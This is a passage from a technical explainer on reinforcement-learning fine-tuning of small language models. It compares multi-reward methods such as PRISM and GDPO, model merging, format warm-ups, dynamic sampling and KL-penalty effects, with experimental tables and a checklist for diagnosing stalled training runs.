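| | GDPO | 76.6% | 29.0% | 76.6% |
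| | PRISM | 76.7% | 29.2% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Untrained | 81.8% | 33.9% | 48.0% |
| | GDPO | 82.8% | 29.9% | 85.9% |
| | PRISM | 84.1% | 31.9% | 88.2% |

PRISM's advantage over GDPO is mostly in format. Its accuracy was higher in all six comparisons, but by only 0.1 to 4.7 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs. GPQA has 448 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points. On the 3-billion-parameter model, both methods scored lower on GPQA than the untrained model.

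The paper's headline figures look larger because its overall score averages accuracy, format compliance and the share of responses that satisfy both. The paper also reports an 8.0-point lead over GDPO for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but averaging that row like the others gives a lead of 2.6 points, so the 8.0 seems to be an arithmetic error.

PRISM and GDPO performed similarly on tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. PRISM reached 95.2% format compliance and 36.2% accuracy by the strictest measure, compared with 93.8% and 36.4% for GDPO. Replacing PRISM's separate positive policies with a shared one lowered its accuracy on that measure to 34.4%, which suggests a modest benefit from keeping them separate.

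Generating a response took 2.01 seconds with an ordinary policy, 2.04 with PRISM and two rewards, and 2.12 with PRISM and three. These times are for generating one response of about 256 tokens at a time, which leaves the GPU with spare capacity. Computation grows with the number of prefixes, so a busy server would slow down more.

### Training specialists and merging them

Another option is to train several complete models and combine them into one, which takes more compute during training but no extra compute when the final model is used. *CHORUS* (2026) describes an earlier method, Rewarded Soups, which trains one policy per reward and then averages their parameters in chosen proportions. *SMOPD* (2026) trains several teachers, each prioritizing a different reward, and then trains one student to imitate them on the student's own outputs. It reports better results than GDPO at 1.5, 3 and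 7 billion parameters, on rewards for tool-calling accuracy and format and for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Work on separate tasks gives mixed support for merging. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on several domains at once consistently made a model worse at following instructions, so the project merged separately trained specialists. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically detectable difference between merging and joint training on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, but its test was too noisy to detect differences of one or two tasks.

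Merging is riskier when one specialist has learned only an easy reward. Lu and Jiang's conciseness-only model got every problem wrong, and averaging its parameters with an accurate model's could do more harm than good. PRISM reduces this risk by sampling all its rollouts from the combined policy. When each policy generated its own rollouts instead, strict tool-calling accuracy fell from 36.2% to 34.6%.

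## Which other training choices keep a small model from stalling or collapsing?

A run can stall or collapse even with well-chosen rewards. Developers can also change what the model learns before reinforcement learning, which problems it then trains on, how strong the KL penalty is, and how many parameters are updated.

### Teaching the format by example first

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer shows the model complete answers and makes each of their tokens more probable. A short supervised stage can therefore teach the model the required tags, so it doesn't have to find them by chance, and reinforcement learning can then focus on accuracy. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls this a "format warm start". Its base model did not write the required tags reliably, which made the rewards ambiguous.

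A warm-up can also make correct answers possible. *G1* (2025), which trains models to reason about graphs, adds a warm-up for tasks so hard that often every rollout in a group is wrong.

*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) trains a model to classify hateful and propagandistic memes using GRPO, with and without a warm-up. It reports that GRPO helps little without the warm-up, because the model struggles to learn the output structure and the classification at the same time. But the warm-up also taught the correct labels and explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how much learning the format contributed. A warm-up on well-formatted answers to unrelated questions would isolate the effect of the format.

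The choice of examples matters too. In *Learning What to Learn*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers per GSM8K problem from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to measure how hard each problem was for each model. With the same number of training tokens, training on medium problems and then hard ones gave better results than training on a mixture or any single difficulty. They judged this stage by pass@8 because earlier work found that pass@k predicts the outcome of later reinforcement learning more reliably.

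The full method rewrites hard solutions into smaller steps before the supervised stage. During reinforcement learning, it removes problems on which every rollout fails. A stronger model then finds the first error in one failed answer and writes a correction, which becomes a supervised example for the next round. These corrections help the small model with the problems where GRPO provides no signal, but they require access to a stronger model.

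### When reinforcement learning adds to supervised training

A model that still makes mistakes after supervised training doesn't necessarily benefit from GRPO, according to Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, an August 2026 study of structured generation that controls for difficulty. One likely reason is that GRPO learns only from groups that mix right and wrong answers, and two models with the same average accuracy can produce very different numbers of these groups.

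Experiments on synthetic arithmetic suggest the same. *Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL Interplay* summarises work at Carnegie Mellon University in which reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Machine Learning at Scale's *The RL Training Recipe* describes what appears to be the same study, which used a model of 100 million parameters. Problems at the edge were slightly harder than those in pretraining, but the model could still solve them at least once in 128 attempts.

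Supervised training on a model's own correct answers takes less compute than GRPO, but Chaudhry found it less effective. On the integer-counting task described earlier, with three seeds per method, GRPO led by 8.4 points on easy prompts, 9.2 on mixed ones and 10.9 on a curated set. Three rounds of sampling and supervised training narrowed the 10.9-point gap by only 3.2 points.

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, found the opposite order when they trained one model on the same mathematics problems with both methods. Supervised training produced larger gains in mathematics but also larger losses on knowledge tests such as MMLU. The source of the examples may matter, since Chaudhry's came from the model itself and so contained nothing it could not already produce.

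### Skipping prompts that give no signal

DAPO, ByteDance's set of changes to GRPO, includes dynamic sampling. The trainer discards every zero-variance group and keeps drawing new prompts until it has a full batch of groups whose rewards differ, so each update uses the same number of useful prompts.

Dynamic sampling needs more rollouts per update when fewer prompts produce both correct and incorrect answers. With groups of eight and a 2% success rate on every problem, filling a batch of 32 takes about 215 prompts and 1,700 rollouts, so the model updates less than a sixth as often. Each update is more reliable, but dynamic sampling cannot make correct answers more common.

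*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that permanently removing hard problems also wastes useful training data. It instead trains first on a broad set of problems and then on the hard ones with extra guidance.

### How a KL penalty can undo progress

In a zero-variance group, only the KL penalty still updates the model, pulling it back towards the reference model. With the earlier estimate $x - \log x - 1$, the update pushes a sampled token's log-probability by $\beta(x-1)$. If training has doubled the token's probability, $x$ is 0.5, and with $\beta = 0.01$ the push is −0.005.

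That is tiny compared with a typical advantage of around 1. But positive and negative advantages largely cancel on tokens that appear in both right and wrong answers, while the KL penalty keeps pulling in the same direction. Its effect can add up if most groups have no reward signal.

*Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a Manning book chapter with example runs, warns that the KL penalty can contribute to collapse when rewards vanish, but it treats the runs as illustrations because results vary with the seed. Some developers of large models have dropped the penalty. Lambert cites the 2026 report on GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement. Microsoft engineers describe a version that switches on only when the policy's entropy falls below a threshold, to guard against narrowing.

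### Five runs on multiplication

The most direct test of the KL penalty in zero-variance groups is in a master's thesis, *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models* (Tattersall, 2026). Tattersall trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers of two to five digits. Each run lasted 24 hours on one A100 GPU, with eight rollouts per prompt and normally 32 prompts per update. A correct integer between answer tags earned +1, and anything else earned −1. Tattersall briefly tried an extra penalty for format errors, but it was unnecessary and made early training less stable.

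Tattersall reworded the prompt until the untrained model could earn some reward, rather than starting with a supervised warm-up. The most important addition was a worked example that split 12 × 2 into 10 × 2 and 2 × 2. Without it, the model rarely broke a problem into parts.

The baseline used ordinary GRPO with $\beta = 0.01$. More than halfway through training, its accuracy on the three hardest test sets fell to 0% before recovering. Tattersall found that 58.7% of its training prompts were uninformative, with all eight answers right or all eight wrong. The next run set the KL penalty to zero on those prompts and kept it on the rest.

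The table shows accuracy at the end of each run, with greedy decoding and 100 problems per row. No six-digit numbers appeared in training.

| Problem | Untrained | Baseline | No KL on uninformative prompts | DAPO changes | No KL on uninformative prompts, plus sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 digits | 89% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 digits | 30% | 91% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 digits | 0% | 72% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
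| 5 × 5 digits | 0% | 24% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 6 × 3 digits | 1% | 64% | 78% | 66% | 80% |
| Training prompts seen | – | 11,840 | 9,920 | 10,000 | 12,160 |

Better formatting explains little of the improvement. The untrained model made format errors on 21% of the four-digit problems, and it also failed all the problems it formatted correctly.

Removing the penalty on uninformative prompts gave the largest gain, from 24% to 60% on five-digit problems. That rise is more than five times its standard error, and the model had seen fewer prompts than the baseline. The run also didn't crash, but each setting was run only once, so a second baseline run might not have crashed either.

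The constant pull of the penalty is a more plausible cause of the baseline's lost progress than Tattersall's suggestion, a stretch of uninformative prompts. Long stretches of such prompts should have been rare. On average, 13 of the 32 prompts in a batch were still informative. At that rate, a batch with fewer than five informative prompts would occur less than once in 2,000 updates, and the run had only 370.

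The change also cut the total KL penalty by more than half, which is roughly like lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.004 on every prompt. A run with $\beta$ set to 0.004 on all prompts would show whether it matters where the penalty applies or only how strong it is.

The DAPO run used dynamic sampling, removed the KL penalty, penalised responses longer than 900 tokens, and raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. It did worse than the second run on every test set, but better than the baseline on four of the five. Removing the KL penalty may therefore have helped while another change did harm.

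Tattersall mainly blames dynamic sampling. Requiring 32 informative prompts per update made updates so infrequent that the model hardly learned, and the final run therefore used eight. Smaller batches give noisier updates, which could explain some of the instability. Tattersall also suspects the higher clipping limit, but it probably didn't matter because the trainer made only one update per batch.

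The last column adds a sampler that favours problems at the edge of the model's ability. It divides the problems into 16 types by the number of digits in each factor. If $n$ of the eight rollouts are correct, the problem type scores

$$1 - \left|\frac{2n}{8} - 1\right|,$$

which is 1 for four correct answers, 0.25 for one, and 0 for none or eight. The trainer keeps a running average for each type and samples high-scoring types more often, but always gives each type at least a 2% chance. During the run, the favoured problems moved from two digits to five.

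The sampler's benefit is less certain. With it, accuracy on all 500 test problems rose from 84.6% to 87.0%, a gain of about one standard error. The model also processed 23% more prompts in the same 24 hours, apparently because it spent less time on problems it had little chance of solving, where its answers often rambled to the 1,024-token limit. That saving is useful even if the accuracy gain is partly due to chance.

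A fifth run used 20 differently worded prompts instead of one. It was less accurate on nearly every test, including the one with those 20 wordings. *PrAg-PO*, by contrast, reports that training with 13 templates helped a Qwen2.5-Math model of the same size. Those templates called for different ways of reasoning, whereas Tattersall's prompts all called for the same tagged structure, so varying the wording may have added noise without useful variety.

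### One day on four graphics processors

Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, tested how much training on a small budget could achieve. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four A40 graphics processors, with a limit of 24 hours and six rollouts per prompt. Before this training, the model scored 63% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, and 83% on MATH-500.

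| Experiment | Training problems | Token limit | Best AMC23 | Best MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy and format rewards | 18,615, mostly hard | 4,096 | 70% | 84% |
| 2. Same rewards, easier mixture | 7,000, easy and hard | 3,584 | 80% | 85% |
| 3. Accuracy reward depends on length | Same 7,000 | 3,584 | 72.5% | 84.4% |

All three runs reached these scores within 50 to 100 steps and later deteriorated. In the first, responses shrank from nearly 4,000 tokens to about 3,000. After 200 steps they grew again, some became unreadable or switched language, and accuracy fell below 60% on AMC23 and to 80% on MATH-500. The second run declined after 150 to 200 steps, with an unstable KL divergence. In the third, shorter correct answers earned a higher reward and the prompt included an instruction to use English, but responses still began mixing languages after 200 steps.

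Dang and Ngo attribute the first decline to hard problems on which responses often hit the token limit before giving an answer. The results with the easier mixture fit this explanation, but the second experiment also lowered the limit, so it doesn't separate the effect of problem difficulty from that of the limit. A run on the original problems with a higher limit would separate them.

Later work casts doubt on the gains. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested the released models repeatedly and found that their improvements did not hold up. On AIME 2024, the gains fell within the starting model's own variation. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports how wide that variation is, with the starting model scoring from 18.3% to 36.7% over 16 random seeds. In another evaluation, the model from the second experiment scored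 62.5% on AMC23, the same as the starting model.

The evidence for the late decline is somewhat better. The drop in accuracy could also be noise, but the model also visibly began to produce unreadable and mixed-language text. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that supervised training gave more consistent improvements than reinforcement learning, which had little or no significant effect on models already distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

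### Adapters, learning rate and batch size

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For each weight matrix $W$, the model uses $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $r$ is the rank that sets their width, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Tattersall's adapters had rank 128 and 148 million trainable parameters, about 9.6% of the model's size.

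*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) used adapters to repeat Dang and Ngo's three experiments and two others on the same starting model. The adapter-trained models averaged 48.2% to 50.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 41.6% to 48.7% for the models others trained in full. Part of this lead comes from choosing each adapter's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks. Adapters seem able to match full training, but the comparison doesn't show that they are better.

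Wang and colleagues also tested five ranks from 4 to 64, which gave averages between 47.0% and 48.9%, and three learning rates from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, which gave averages between 47.9% and 48.5%. Each average has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so no setting was clearly best.

They suggest that adapters work because the model mainly has to learn a format and can keep its existing knowledge. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a simple optimiser and no adapters performed well while changing less than 0.5% of the parameters, which gives this explanation some support.

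Adapters did not remove the instability. In most of the *Tina* runs, the format reward peaked or became erratic, often as response length reached its minimum and began to rise. Accuracy on the training problems did not shift in the same way. The best checkpoint came just before or around the shift in the format reward, so that shift may be an early sign to stop training.

With small batches, PPO's learned value function may be worth the extra compute. In *To Critic or Not to Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs on control, mathematics and computer-terminal tasks. PPO generally did better at small batch sizes, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. The runs covered many kinds of task, so they don't show whether PPO would get a stalled small language model improving again.

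### What to check in a stalled run

The cheapest checks come first, and several need no further training.

1. Test the starting model and the stalled one at least ten times each if the benchmark is small. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that fewer runs leave too much noise.
2. Read some responses and score them again with an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer, since the tag extractor described earlier missed most of the correct ones.
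3. Plot accuracy separately from the total reward. If accuracy falls while the total rises, as in Lu and Jiang's runs, the rewards probably conflict and need to change.
4. Count the groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If nearly every answer is wrong, use easier problems or supervised examples, as He, Zhang and colleagues did. If nearly every answer is right, use harder problems or stop.
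5. Check how many responses reach the token limit. If many do, raise the limit or use easier problems, since Dang and Ngo's first run deteriorated under these conditions.
6. Turn off any KL penalty in groups whose rewards are all equal. This was the most effective change in Tattersall's experiments.
7. If responses have become unreadable or the format reward erratic, return to a checkpoint from before the change, where the *Tina* runs usually did best.
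8. Adjust the adapter rank and learning rate last. Within the ranges that Wang and colleagues tested, they moved the average by no more than 2 points, though a learning rate far outside that range could still be the cause.
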